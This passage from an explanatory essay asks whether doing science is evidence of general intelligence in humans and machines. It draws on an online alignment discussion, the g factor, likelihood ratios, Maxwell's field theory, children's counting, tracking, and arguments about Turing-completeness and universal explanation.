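# Whether the ability to do science is evidence of general intelligence in humans and in machines

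## The argument and the ideas it rests on

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many different domains, including ones that played no part in a system's evolution or training. Humans are the standard example. They lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all of their history, yet people with much the same brains later worked out the orbits of the planets, the structure of the atom and the distribution of the prime numbers. Some writers on the mind and on artificial intelligence consider this the best evidence that human intelligence is general.

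Others doubt the inference, for different reasons. Human minds may be bundles of specialised faculties that scientists put to new uses. They may have limits that nobody can notice from inside. Or science may be the work of whole cultures over many generations, which would make it poor evidence about any one mind. If doing science does show that a human is generally intelligent, there is still the question of whether it would show the same about a machine.

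### The exchange under Ruthenis's post

In 2023 Thane Ruthenis published *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about the risks of AI. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) His central claim was that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system that acquires it will in time far outstrip any that lacks it. On his account, a weak AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would have the same general ability as a human but might achieve less. He doubted that outsiders could reliably tell it from a very capable system without that ability, because the two would behave much alike.

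A commenter asked how Ruthenis knows that humans are generally intelligent if behaviour cannot settle the matter for machines, and whether he was looking into his own mind and assuming that other people's minds work the same way. Ruthenis answered that he was, more or less. He also argued that human understanding appears to be Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited time and memory it could carry out any computation that a computer can, and that nobody has yet met anything that humans cannot model.

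The commenter was surprised by this choice of evidence. They would have pointed first to the fact that humans generalised to doing science, and ranked introspection and the theoretical argument far below it. Ruthenis replied that he had meant to include science. He said that doing science implies learning and inventing new abstractions, and that no one has found a limit to how far that can go.

The commenter and Ruthenis used science as evidence in different ways, though they seem to agree. The commenter treated it as an achievement that a narrower mind would probably not have managed. Ruthenis treated it more as a continuing search, in which people keep investigating new parts of the world and keep failing to find one that permanently defeats them. An achievement can show that a mind is able to reach well beyond its origins. Whether the mind has any limit is a separate question, for which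 the failure to find one is the relevant evidence, though it is more awkward to use.

The commenter also argued that if science is what reveals general intelligence in people, behavioural tests for machines should be possible after all. The two then discussed a test in which developers withhold later discoveries from an AI's training data and see whether it can make them.

### The argument in steps

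Neither of them set the argument out formally. Put together, their remarks amount to this:

1. Science requires people to learn abstractions and to invent new ones.
2. Humans do this in domains remote from those in which they evolved.
3. Nobody has found a limit to it.
4. So human intelligence is general.

This is an argument from evidence, so its strength depends on how well the three premises support the conclusion, which they do not prove. A mind could have a wide but limited range and not yet have reached the limit. All three premises would then be true, but a strong reading of the conclusion would be false.

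How much the argument relies on each premise depends heavily on what "general" means. If it means only that humans can learn a far wider range of things than other animals can, nearly all the support comes from the premises about abstractions and remote domains, and the argument loses little without the claim about limits. If it means that humans can understand anything, the argument relies mostly on the claim about limits, since no list of past successes covers everything. Much of the disagreement comes from people defending the weaker conclusion against critics of the stronger one.

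Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Those who think the mind is specialised mostly deny that the domains of science are as remote as they look, because they think a physicist still uses faculties that evolved for handling objects, space and other people. Those who credit culture object to the word "humans". A second commenter under Ruthenis's post made this objection, arguing that language allowed people to pool learning abilities that many other animals share. A related worry is that very few people have ever invented an important scientific concept. Ruthenis holds that nearly all humans are generally intelligent, but it is unclear what the achievements of a few show about everybody else.

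People who believe in cognitive closure dispute the premise about limits. A mind is cognitively closed to some part of reality if its make-up prevents it from forming the concepts needed to understand that part. These critics can grant that nobody has found a limit and reply that nobody would, because a mind with such a limit may be unable even to frame the question it cannot answer.

For machines, the first premise is already doubtful, because some discoveries involve no new abstraction. They come from interpolation, which means combining known concepts to reach a result. A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, learns from writing on far more subjects than any scientist could study, so it may be able to get further than a scientist by interpolation alone.

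### General intelligence, universality and abstraction

The reference entry *General intelligence*, also from LessWrong, starts by comparing species. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn a huge variety of subjects for which they have no instincts. The entry defines "general intelligence" as whatever capacity makes this possible. It sensibly leaves the mechanism open, because including a theory of how the capacity works would assume answers to some of what people are arguing about.

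Generality in this sense means breadth, and a system can be extremely good at something without having it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could plan superbly within the game's legal moves but could not learn about any other domain. A general system trying to win the same match might discover that its opponent is a person who needs sleep, and that a phone call at night would interrupt that sleep. AlphaGo could never arrive at that plan, however well it played, because it could not represent telephones or sleep.

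Breadth without much skill also seems possible. *General intelligence* allows for a mind weaker than a human's overall but far more general than a chimpanzee's. An important scientific discovery takes skill as well as breadth, so someone who fails to make one may lack only the skill.

The entry also does not claim that humans are perfectly general. They find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively a much easier problem. Some problems are also beyond any mind that fits inside the universe. One example is recovering a long random string from the output of a secure hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody can feasibly reverse. The person who chose the string can write a trivial program that "solves" this problem by storing the answer, but no general reasoner could match that program without access to the string. The entry therefore treats generality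 as a matter of degree, in which humans have significantly more than chimpanzees and some future AI system might have significantly more than humans.

Universality is a stronger property. A universal mind could model anything that can be modelled, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis thinks humans are universal and attributes our failures to limited working memory and processing, which pen and paper can partly offset. The hash puzzle doesn't refute this, since a mind with unlimited time could try every possible string. Unlike the comparative property, universality has no degrees. The commenter who raised the question about humans accepted this but rejected the claim that general intelligence is all or nothing. Those two views are consistent as long as universality and the comparative property are kept distinct.

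An abstraction is a concept that stands for many particulars and has rules of its own. In Ruthenis's examples, a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy, a mass of traders becomes a market, and a sequence of words and imagined events becomes a plot. Because the rules change at each step, someone can know grammar perfectly without knowing how stories work. Abstractions also save effort, because a person who can think about "the market" does not have to keep thousands of traders in mind.

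Science depends on abstractions throughout. Geneticists reasoned productively about genes for decades before anyone knew what a gene consists of, because the concept had its own rules about inheritance that they could use without knowing the chemistry. Every biology student learns that concept, but very few people have ever invented one like it. The first premise of the argument covers both learning and inventing abstractions, though the evidence that people can invent them comes from a much smaller group than the evidence that they can learn them.

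### The g factor

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" to mean something else, the g factor, which is the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this tendency in students' marks. *General intelligence* gives an example in which French and English scores had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. By pooling many tests, Spearman could construct a central score that correlated more strongly with French, at 0.88.

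A simple model explains the pattern. Put all scores on the same standard scale and suppose that each is a mixture of g and influences peculiar to that subject:

French = *a* × g + other influences

English = *b* × g + different influences

If the other influences are unrelated to g and to each other, the correlation between French and English is *a* × *b*. Treating the central score as g itself, *a* is 0.88, and *b* must then be 0.67 / 0.88, or about 0.76. Each subject correlates with g more strongly than the two subjects correlate with each other, as Spearman found. (The entry takes the correlation of 0.67 to mean that English scores predict 67% of the variation in French. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the right figure is about 45%. For the central score it is about 77%.)

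All of these numbers describe differences between people. A capacity that everyone has to the same degree doesn't make their scores differ, so it contributes nothing to any correlation. In a population of identical copies of one physicist, every member could learn any science, but a psychologist who tested them would find no g factor because there would be no real differences for it to summarise. A general factor could also appear among animals that have only separate, narrow skills and can't learn anything outside them, if the better-fed animals were better at every skill because of their nutrition.

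*General intelligence* makes the point with an analogy to flight. An engineer who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air at all. Measuring which pigeons fly slightly faster or turn slightly tighter, and extracting a "Fly-Q" from the results, would not help much. Similarly, what separates humans from chimpanzees is a different question from what separates one student from another. Ruthenis's theory tries to answer both. It holds that people share the same general algorithm and differ in g roughly as they differ in working memory, because the algorithm has more resources to run on in some people than in others. This is speculative, but it shows how a person with a low test score could be just as general as one with a high score.

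### What counts as evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it counts:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the hypothesis is true) / P(observation if it is false)

Suppose a man comes home in a wet coat, and his wife wonders whether it has rained. The chance of a wet coat is perhaps 90% if it rained and perhaps 10% if it didn't, since he might have walked past a sprinkler. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9. If she thought rain was 25% likely before she saw the coat, her odds were 1 to 3. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 3, so rain is now 75% likely. If she had noticed only that he was carrying an umbrella, which he does every day, the ratio would have been 1 and her estimate would have stayed at 25%.

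The ratio also depends on the alternative. If a water main has burst outside the house, anyone coming in would be soaked whatever the weather, so a wet coat is about as likely without rain as with it. The coat is strong evidence for rain over an ordinary dry day, but almost no evidence for rain over a dry day with a burst main.

The argument from science has the same structure. If the rival hypothesis is that humans have only a fixed stock of narrow instincts, physics is very improbable, and its existence counts heavily against that hypothesis. If the rival is a set of specialised but adaptable faculties, together with language and many generations of accumulated knowledge, physics is much less surprising, and the ratio falls. Most of the later disputes are about how far it falls. The numerator, the probability of science given general intelligence, is also open to question. General intelligence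 does not guarantee that science will appear by any particular time, since, as Ruthenis notes, humans went on foraging for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size.

Likelihood ratios also help rank other kinds of evidence. *General intelligence* grants that the g factor is some evidence for general intelligence in the species-wide sense, because IQ would probably not exist if general intelligence did not. It says the same of John von Neumann, who was more productive across several disciplines than his academic contemporaries. It puts much more weight on the comparison with chimpanzees, because humans can both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while chimpanzees can do neither. That ranking seems right, but humans are the only known species that can do either, so any other trait peculiar to humans, such as language, accompanies these abilities just as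 reliably.

For a similar reason, introspection is probably weak evidence of general intelligence. A person whose mind could handle only certain kinds of concept might well still feel able to think about anything. If so, that feeling is nearly as likely in a limited mind as in a general one.

Ruthenis wrote that without general intelligence, he would expect animal minds to differ more in what they can do, humans to generalise less well and the universe to be harder for us to comprehend. These claims concern the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if he were wrong. They are the right sort of claim to make, whether or not they are true. But the success of science and the absence of anything we cannot model are largely the same observation, as Ruthenis's reply to the commenter implies, so multiplying in a likelihood ratio for each would count much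 of the evidence twice.

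## The case from transfer: minds shaped by foraging learned to do physics

The argument from science doesn't need any claim about limits. Natural selection favours an ability only if it helps its owners to survive or reproduce. Understanding quantum mechanics did neither for anyone in the Stone Age, and the theory is only about a century old, so selection has had no time to adapt people to it since. Organic chemistry is not much older, yet people learn both subjects with the same brain. Whatever abilities selection did favour in our ancestors must therefore work far outside the conditions that shaped them.

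This is an argument from transfer, the use of an ability outside the domain where it developed. Ruthenis's questioner seems to have had this argument in mind when they ranked science above introspection as evidence. Its conclusion is only that human intelligence is far broader than a chimpanzee's.

A single case of transfer would prove little. Noses did not evolve to hold up spectacles, and the fact that they can does not make them general-purpose organs. Success in science is harder to attribute to chance because it spans so many fields. Navigating by the stars might give foragers a head start in astronomy, but the same brains also do geology, immunology and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics). It is unlikely that each of these happens to resemble a task foragers already performed.

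*General intelligence* applies this reasoning to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If humans are better at a great many tasks, those tasks probably share some mental work, even where nobody can see it. Someone who knows a little about the brain might notice that a ship's captain and a smith both plan in sequences of grouped actions and correct their movements as they go. An ancient Greek would have thought their jobs quite different, since knowing about ships doesn't help with anvils. A species whose brain improved at this planning and correction would become better at both sailing and smithing. The entry presents this example as a simplified picture of a much more complicated story.

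Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare humans with machines in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, could not play draughts. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo was more general because it could learn chess and Atari games as well as Go, but it couldn't go to a shop for milk. Humans are far more general than either, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that human intelligence is "not universal", because people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs within the time limits of a game.

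Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest judging generality by how much a system can learn, not by how much it knows. Suppose Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. Humans learn more like Beth than mice do. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a formal theory of generality. This is a weakness in the argument from transfer, because physics seems very far from foraging but we have no way to measure the distance.

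### Maxwell and the electromagnetic field

The argument would be more convincing with an account of how people get from familiar concepts to ones that none of their ancestors had. Nancy Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, offers one from the history of physics. She assumes that scientists extend and refine the methods people use on ordinary problems. One of these is the mental model, a simplified version of a situation that a person can play forward in the imagination. Psychologists who favour this idea think the ability first developed for moving around, since an animal that can foresee the result of a jump has an advantage. Scientists can use the same sort of model for things that have nothing to do with bodily movement.

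A scientist turns a model into an abstraction by ignoring the right details. Anyone who imagines a spring imagines a particular one, with a certain length and number of coils. To reason about all springs, they must leave those features unspecified. To reason about everything that oscillates in the same simple way, including a pendulum making small swings, they must also ignore the fact that it is a spring. Nersessian calls this generic abstraction. Newton did it when he treated both a planet and a cannonball as a mass concentrated at a point, which allowed one law to cover the motion of both.

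The model a person chooses affects what they infer. Nersessian cites an experiment by Gentner and Gentner in which some people thought of electricity as flowing water and others as a swarm of moving objects. The experimenters could trace particular inferences, including some mistakes, directly to one model or the other.

James Clerk Maxwell's route to the electromagnetic field is one of Nersessian's main examples. Michael Faraday had described magnetism in terms of lines of force, the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. In a paper of 1861–62, Maxwell looked for a mechanical system that would behave as those lines do. He imagined space full of tiny vortices, each spinning around a line of force. A spinning vortex bulges at the sides and shortens, so it pushes its neighbours away and pulls along its own length, and magnetic lines behave as if they did the same. Nersessian points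 out that no existing system in mechanics matched the problem, so Maxwell had to construct his own analogy by combining what he knew about fluids, elastic solids and magnets.

The first version of Maxwell's model had a mechanical fault. Neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, so their surfaces move in opposite directions where they meet and would rub. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears. Maxwell put layers of small rolling particles between his vortices and let the flow of these particles represent electric current. If one vortex speeds up, it pushes the particles beside it, and they pass the change on to the next vortex. That push corresponds to electromagnetic induction, in which a changing magnetic field drives a current. The model now combined parts from the physics of continuous materials with parts from machines.

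Maxwell then argued, partly for mechanical reasons, that the medium must be elastic, somewhere between rigid and fluid. Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, describes how he used this conjecture to rewrite Ampère's law, which relates magnetism to electric current. In an elastic medium the particles can shift slightly even where no ordinary current can flow, and a changing shift acts like a brief current of its own. Maxwell called it the displacement current. In suitable units, the change to the law was:

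Before: magnetic circulation around a loop = current through the loop

After: magnetic circulation around a loop = current through the loop + displacement current through the loop

An elastic medium can also carry waves. When Maxwell calculated their speed, it came out close to the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light is a wave in the same medium. In 1865 he derived his equations again without the vortices and wheels. Physicists later dropped the medium as well, and an engineer can now design an aerial by thinking about the field alone, as an abstraction with its own rules.

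Davies (1999), summarizing research on this case, reports that Maxwell's final laws cannot be mapped back onto the mechanical systems he had used to construct them. This matters for the argument from transfer because, if Maxwell had only rearranged what he knew about fluids and gears, his laws should still describe some possible arrangement of fluids and gears.

Not everyone accepts that the model contributed so much. Nersessian, in *Maxwell and “the Method of Physical Analogy”*, recalls her surprise at how many commentators had treated Maxwell's analogies as "merely suggestive". If they are right, Maxwell reached the equations some other way and the wheels mostly illustrated them. Her view seems more plausible than theirs for the displacement current, because Maxwell introduced it as a consequence of elasticity. Still, the reasoning an author publishes may not be the reasoning that led to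 the result.

Maxwell also had help. Nersessian (2009), in *Conceptual Change*, stresses his training in Scotland and Cambridge, his colleagues' liking for mechanical analogies, and the Victorian fascination with machines. French physicists with different training worked on the same problem but did not reach his equations. His case shows how far a well-equipped mind can get by reasoning from vortices and wheels, but hardly anyone has invented a concept like the field.

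### How children build the counting numbers

Almost everyone has acquired a concept that was new to them. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2004) argues that children do this when they learn to count. She calls this kind of learning "bootstrapping", meaning that a person ends up with concepts more powerful than any they started with.

Babies have at least two ways of representing number, and other primates share both. One is approximate. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed seven-month-olds arrays of dots until they grew bored, then changed the number. The babies looked with new interest when 8 dots became 16 or 16 became 32, but not when the change was between 8 and 12 or between 16 and 24. Whether they noticed a change depended on the ratio of the two numbers, and 2 to 3 was too close.

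The other system keeps track of individual objects. Infants of 10 to 14 months watched an experimenter put objects into an opaque box, and then reached in to get them. They searched for exactly three objects after seeing three go in, but after seeing four, they often gave up after finding only one. The approximate system distinguishes 4 from 1 much more easily than 3 from 2, so it cannot be responsible for this failure. The infants seem to hold a separate symbol in mind for each object, up to a limit of three.

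Neither system can represent exactly 15. The approximate one also can't capture the fact that each whole number is one more than the last, because it can't distinguish 24 from 25. If Carey is right that children have to construct this idea, learning to count should be hard, and it is. Young two-year-olds can recite the number words while touching objects, but they take about another year and a half to work out what counting is for.

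Children learn what number words mean in stages. At first a child knows only "one". Asked for one penny, she hands over one, but asked for two or five she grabs a handful, which is no bigger for "five" than for "two". Six to nine months later she learns "two", and some months after that "three". A few months later she understands the whole counting system. If she then gives the wrong number and counts to check, she adds or removes objects as needed. Children at the earlier stages almost always add more, even when they were asked for four objects and have just counted six.

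Carey explains the last step as follows. The child has learned the number words as an ordered list with no meaning, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". She has also learned the first few words separately, in much the way that she learned "a" and the plural, using the system that tracks individual objects. She then notices a similarity between two kinds of order. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to a set. From this she infers a rule:

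If a number word means *n*, the next word in the list means *n* + 1.

The rule lets her understand "five" and "six" without learning them one at a time. The words had been placeholders, and she got their meanings from the analogy.

Evidence from several languages supports the idea that grammar helps children learn what number words mean. Chinese and Japanese do not mark singular and plural, and children who speak them learn what "one" means several months later than English-speaking children do, although they can recite the number words just as early. Russian uses different plural forms for two to four and for five to ten. Russian children who know the meaning of only "one" or "two" already give smaller sets when asked for "three" or "four" than when asked for "five" or more.

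Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets of individuals*, found two reasons to doubt that the approximate number system gives the number words their meaning. Children could not estimate the size of sets larger than four until about six months after they mastered counting. When they misapplied the words "one" to "four", their errors also lacked the pattern that approximate magnitudes would produce.

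The inference to the rule is easier to challenge. Rips and colleagues (2006) consider children who can count only to nine. Their experience fits both ordinary numbers and arithmetic modulo 10, where counting returns to the start after nine. Teaching them more number words doesn't rule out cyclic systems, because for any limit *n* there is one that repeats just beyond it. Children do settle on numbers that go on for ever, so they must get that idea from somewhere, and if it is innate, they construct less of the number concept themselves than Carey thinks.

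Even on Carey's account, children learn the list of number words from adults. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people without such a list, do not represent large exact numbers, according to work by Peter Gordon that she describes. Counting is therefore better evidence that people can learn powerful new abstractions than that they can invent them unaided. But unlike Maxwell's achievement, it is evidence about nearly everybody.

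### How likely science would be without general intelligence

Suppose that humans have only a set of special-purpose skills, that these skills cannot be combined, and that each science has a 1 in 10 chance of suiting one of them. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. If the chances are independent, the probability that humans could do five different sciences is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If general intelligence would give humans a 50% chance of being able to do all five, the likelihood ratio is 50,000 in favor of general intelligence.

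If the five sciences all need the same skill, one lucky match is enough for all of them, so the probability rises to 1 in 10 and the ratio falls to 5. A long list of sciences is therefore impressive only if the sciences require different mental abilities. This is awkward for defenders of the argument, because *General intelligence* holds that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common.

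The most plausible rival explanation is that humans evolved a few skills, such as tracking, toolmaking, language and reasoning about other people, and later recombined them. A physicist might use a toolmaker's feel for objects to imagine a mechanism, language to describe it and social reasoning to guess which objections colleagues will raise. Maxwell's idle wheels fit this account well, as does Carey's child, who combines a sense of small sets with grammar and a memorised list. The likelihood ratio against this rival is much closer to 1 than it was against the isolated skills.

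If people do science by recombining older skills, as the rival account holds, something has to do the recombining. Other primates have both of the number systems that babies have, yet they do not build the whole numbers as children do. Whatever allows humans to combine old skills until they cover organic chemistry and astrophysics is general intelligence in the comparative sense. *General intelligence* accepts this kind of reuse. It says that people write computer programs with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, and gives this as one reason they are so bad at it.

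The rival explanation matters more for the claim that humans can understand anything, because a mind that builds all its ideas from a few ingredients might eventually need an idea it cannot build from them.

### Tracking as the first science

In *Tracking Science* (2013), Louis Liebenberg challenges the argument by denying that foraging and physics are so far apart. He starts from a puzzle that troubled the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought natural selection could only have given early humans a brain slightly better than an ape's, and so concluded that undirected evolution could not explain the human brain. Liebenberg, who left a degree in physics and mathematics and learned to track with hunters in the Kalahari, thinks foragers needed scientific reasoning to find their food.

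Liebenberg distinguishes two kinds of tracking. In systematic tracking, the hunter follows one sign after another and generalises from experience, for example about which prints belong to porcupines. In speculative tracking, the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predicts where it went and looks for signs there. On hard ground this may be the only way to catch up with the animal. He illustrates the difference with the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise every day can predict that it will rise tomorrow. If they also suppose that the Earth rotates, they can predict that the sun will not rise every day at the North Pole, which they would not have concluded by generalising from the sunrises they had seen.

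One of Liebenberg's teachers, !Nam!kabe Molote, found where a wildebeest had slept and followed its tracks to an area with older prints from the same animal. He inferred that it fed there and, since it was about midday, that it was probably resting in the shade nearby. He found it under a tree. Near Cape Town, Liebenberg himself found that a caracal, a kind of wild cat, had pounced twice, but he saw no sign of prey. He first suspected a mouse, but there were no mouse prints, and the marks of the second leap were deep although the cat had landed only a short distance away. The next day it occurred to him that the caracal had jumped straight up to catch a bird in the air, which he had not known caracals could do.

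This is abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. Lenssen-Erz and Pastoors (2021), in *Reading Spoor*, also see abduction in tracking, and they cite tests of trackers' reliability. In one, San trackers identified an animal's species, sex and age class, and the age of its tracks, with 98% accuracy. In another, Inuit hunters reading polar bear tracks scored 74% on a measure of agreement with one another. These results show that trackers are very skilled, but a person could identify tracks accurately by recognising patterns, without inventing hypotheses. The stories are better evidence for Liebenberg's thesis, though the main character of the caracal story had studied the philosophy of science.

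His dates also rest on indirect evidence. He traces systematic tracking back about two million years, to the hunting of *Homo erectus*, and speculative tracking back at least 71,000 years, to the earliest evidence of bows and arrows. Prey animals watch the trail behind them, so he argues that an archer could get close only by predicting where they would go. That is a reasonable guess about what archers needed, but we can't confirm from arrowheads how archers thought.

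Liebenberg (2013), in *The Origin of Science*, suggests that the form of scientific reasoning may be innate. If he is right, selection would have favoured it directly, so physics would be less surprising and would be weaker evidence that human abilities extend far beyond what selection favoured. This would weaken only one part of the argument from transfer, because the subject matter still had to change. The hidden causes that trackers infer are animals, which they have seen many times and whose point of view they can partly imagine. Nobody had ever seen an electromagnetic field, and Maxwell had to work out what kind of thing it was as well as what it was doing.

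Liebenberg's thesis therefore supports the conclusion, but by a different route. A habit of guessing at unseen causes and checking the guesses would be useful in almost any domain, and an ability first used to hunt antelope and later to study electrons is general by the comparative standard. If the thesis is right, it explains where some of that generality came from.

Liebenberg has not yet established that tracking uses the same reasoning as physics and mathematics, and *The CyberTracker Story* (2026) still lists this as something to show. The link to mathematics looks harder to establish, because a tracker can test a guess by looking for the next footprint, but observation can't settle a claim about every prime number.

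## The case from universality: a mind that can model anything that can be modelled

An ability can transfer far from its origins and still have a limit. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that human understanding has one. In the New Statesman (2010), he suggested that some of reality might be beyond our brains, just as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee. He thought we would reach our limits first with very complex systems, above all the brain, and that computers might make future discoveries by "brute force".

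The physicist David Deutsch rejects this kind of speculation in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his argument. If our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Deutsch quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If Rees thinks our brains lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, he must think that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that people can explain anything that has an explanation, and calls them "universal explainers".

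According to *Book Review*, a summary of Deutsch's book, he thinks a good explanation accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by saying that the goddess Persephone had gone to the underworld, but another goddess or another journey would have explained it just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but its details are harder to change because the same tilt has to give Australia summer while Greece has winter.

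Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from mathematics. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he argues that people can imagine and model any mathematical object. If everything in the universe consists of simpler parts that follow mathematical rules, people can in principle model all of it. Some systems may be too big for us to model even with abstractions and pen and paper, but he thinks there is no kind of system that we are inherently unable to model.

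Ruthenis adds that any capable agent would need this ability. An agent is part of the world, so its mind can't hold the whole world and has to work with summaries. It can't know in advance what rules the next summary will follow. Knowing particle physics, for example, doesn't prepare it for geopolitics. This is a good reason for an agent to be adaptable, but it doesn't show that an agent must be able to model everything, since foxes also live in a world much larger than their minds and survive without being able to model quantum mechanics.

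Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended a version of the claim in December 2025, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun had said that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers the exchange. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains "approximate Turing Machines", and said the same of AI foundation models, the large systems that developers adapt to many tasks.

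Hassabis uses these words in an unusual way. He uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given unlimited resources, which is close to what Ruthenis means by universality. He seems to use "universal intelligence" to mean something stronger, such as excelling at every problem with the resources one actually has. No finite system could do that, so he can say that brains are general while admitting that even Magnus Carlsen doesn't play perfect chess.

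### How little it takes to run any program

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless strip of paper, following a fixed table of rules. Nielsen points out in *Interesting problems* that Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of universal computation with pencil and paper, before anyone had built a modern computer. Turing found that a single machine could do the work of any other if its strip contained the other machine's rules. A system is Turing-complete if it can do the same.

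The paper is essential for tasks such as checking that every opening bracket in a formula has a matching closing bracket. A machine with paper can count as high as it needs to, but one with only rules can count only up to some fixed number, so it will fail on a formula with too many brackets inside one another.

Apart from the paper, the requirements are tiny. A system called Rule 110 consists of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and one rule for writing the next row underneath:

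The new cell is 1 if the cell above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is 1, unless the cell above and both its neighbours are all 1.

Starting from a single 1, the rule gives:

```
00001
00011
00111
01101
11111
```

The fourth row has a 0 between its 1s because the cell above the 0 and both of that cell's neighbours were 1. Matthew Cook proved that a row of cells following this rule can run any program if the row is long enough and starts with the right pattern. A child could apply the rule, but writing a useful program for it would be very tedious.

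Another example is a computer with only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. It has no instruction for adding, but it can add by subtracting twice:

*b* − (0 − *a*) = *b* + *a*

Programmers can build everything else a computer does in similarly roundabout ways.

A critic in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* mentioned both systems to show how low the threshold is, and added that no ordinary computer can go beyond it. Deutsch likewise said in an interview on the podcast Naval that aliens might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but that these could not compute anything ours can't. He regards this as a claim about physics, which could be wrong if quantum theory is wrong.

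The low threshold makes it hard to use Turing-completeness to explain what is special about people. A chimpanzee trained to turn over tiles according to Rule 110, and given as many tiles as it needed, could also run any program, but it would be no closer to understanding quantum theory. So we can show that people are Turing-complete without pointing to science, and that result doesn't tell us whether they can do science.

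### Running a program and understanding it

A person with pen and paper can run any program by following its steps. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book objected that a truly universal machine has infinite memory and that no human does. Another replied that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That reply seems good enough, because any program that finishes uses only a finite amount.

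People also make mistakes. One of Ruthenis's commenters thinks the conscious mind can reliably follow only tens of steps of a program, and counts this as evidence against his view. Suppose someone gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Their chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If they do each step three times and accept the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 3 in a million per step, and the chance of completing all 10,000 correctly rises to 97%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which real mistakes often aren't. Still, unreliability seems to be a limit that people can overcome by writing down their work and taking the time to repeat it.

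It is harder to show that someone who can follow a program can also understand what it does. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese well by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepted that the man and his rulebook might understand Chinese together, but not that the man does. On this view, Einstein's use of a pencil was different because the important results ended up in his head, where he could reason further with them.

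The same participant imagined teaching logic to their kindergarten self. The child could have learned each operation on the symbols, but would not have known what any of it was for and could not have worked it out again after forgetting it.

Another participant gave the example of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition:

A(0, *n*) = *n* + 1

A(*m*, 0) = A(*m* − 1, 1)

A(*m*, *n*) = A(*m* − 1, A(*m*, *n* − 1))

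The values of the Ackermann function grow very fast. A(2, 2) is 7 and A(3, 2) is 29, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the participant could compute A(5, 5) by following the definition, but doubted that this would have much to do with understanding the result. A student can also understand why A(5, 5) is so large, and prove that the calculation would eventually end, even though nobody will ever write the number out.

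Deutsch himself insists on this distinction in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), where he imagines that an extraterrestrial gives us an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but it could not show us how to prevent the explosion. We would need theories of our own even to know which designs to ask about. Someone who simulated the ship by hand would be in much the same position.

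Turing's result shows that people can understand everything only if understanding is the same as computing, and in that case it shows the same about a row of cells. When someone in the online discussion objected that Deutsch wasn't talking about Turing-completeness, a critic replied that there was then no longer a strong reason to believe in universal explanation.

Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't remove the difficulty. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but that doesn't make it supernatural. A theory beyond us could be just as lawful, and more capable minds could explain it to one another. Deutsch can reply that we explain things and chimpanzees don't, and that explainers have no higher level to reach. But he and Rees disagree about that last claim.

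### Understanding a theory and discovering it

Deutsch's claim covers discovering theories as well as understanding them, which matters because a mind that could understand any theory might still be unable to discover most of them. A review on Fourmilab summarises his view as being that people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting with conjecture and criticism or by building the tools they need.

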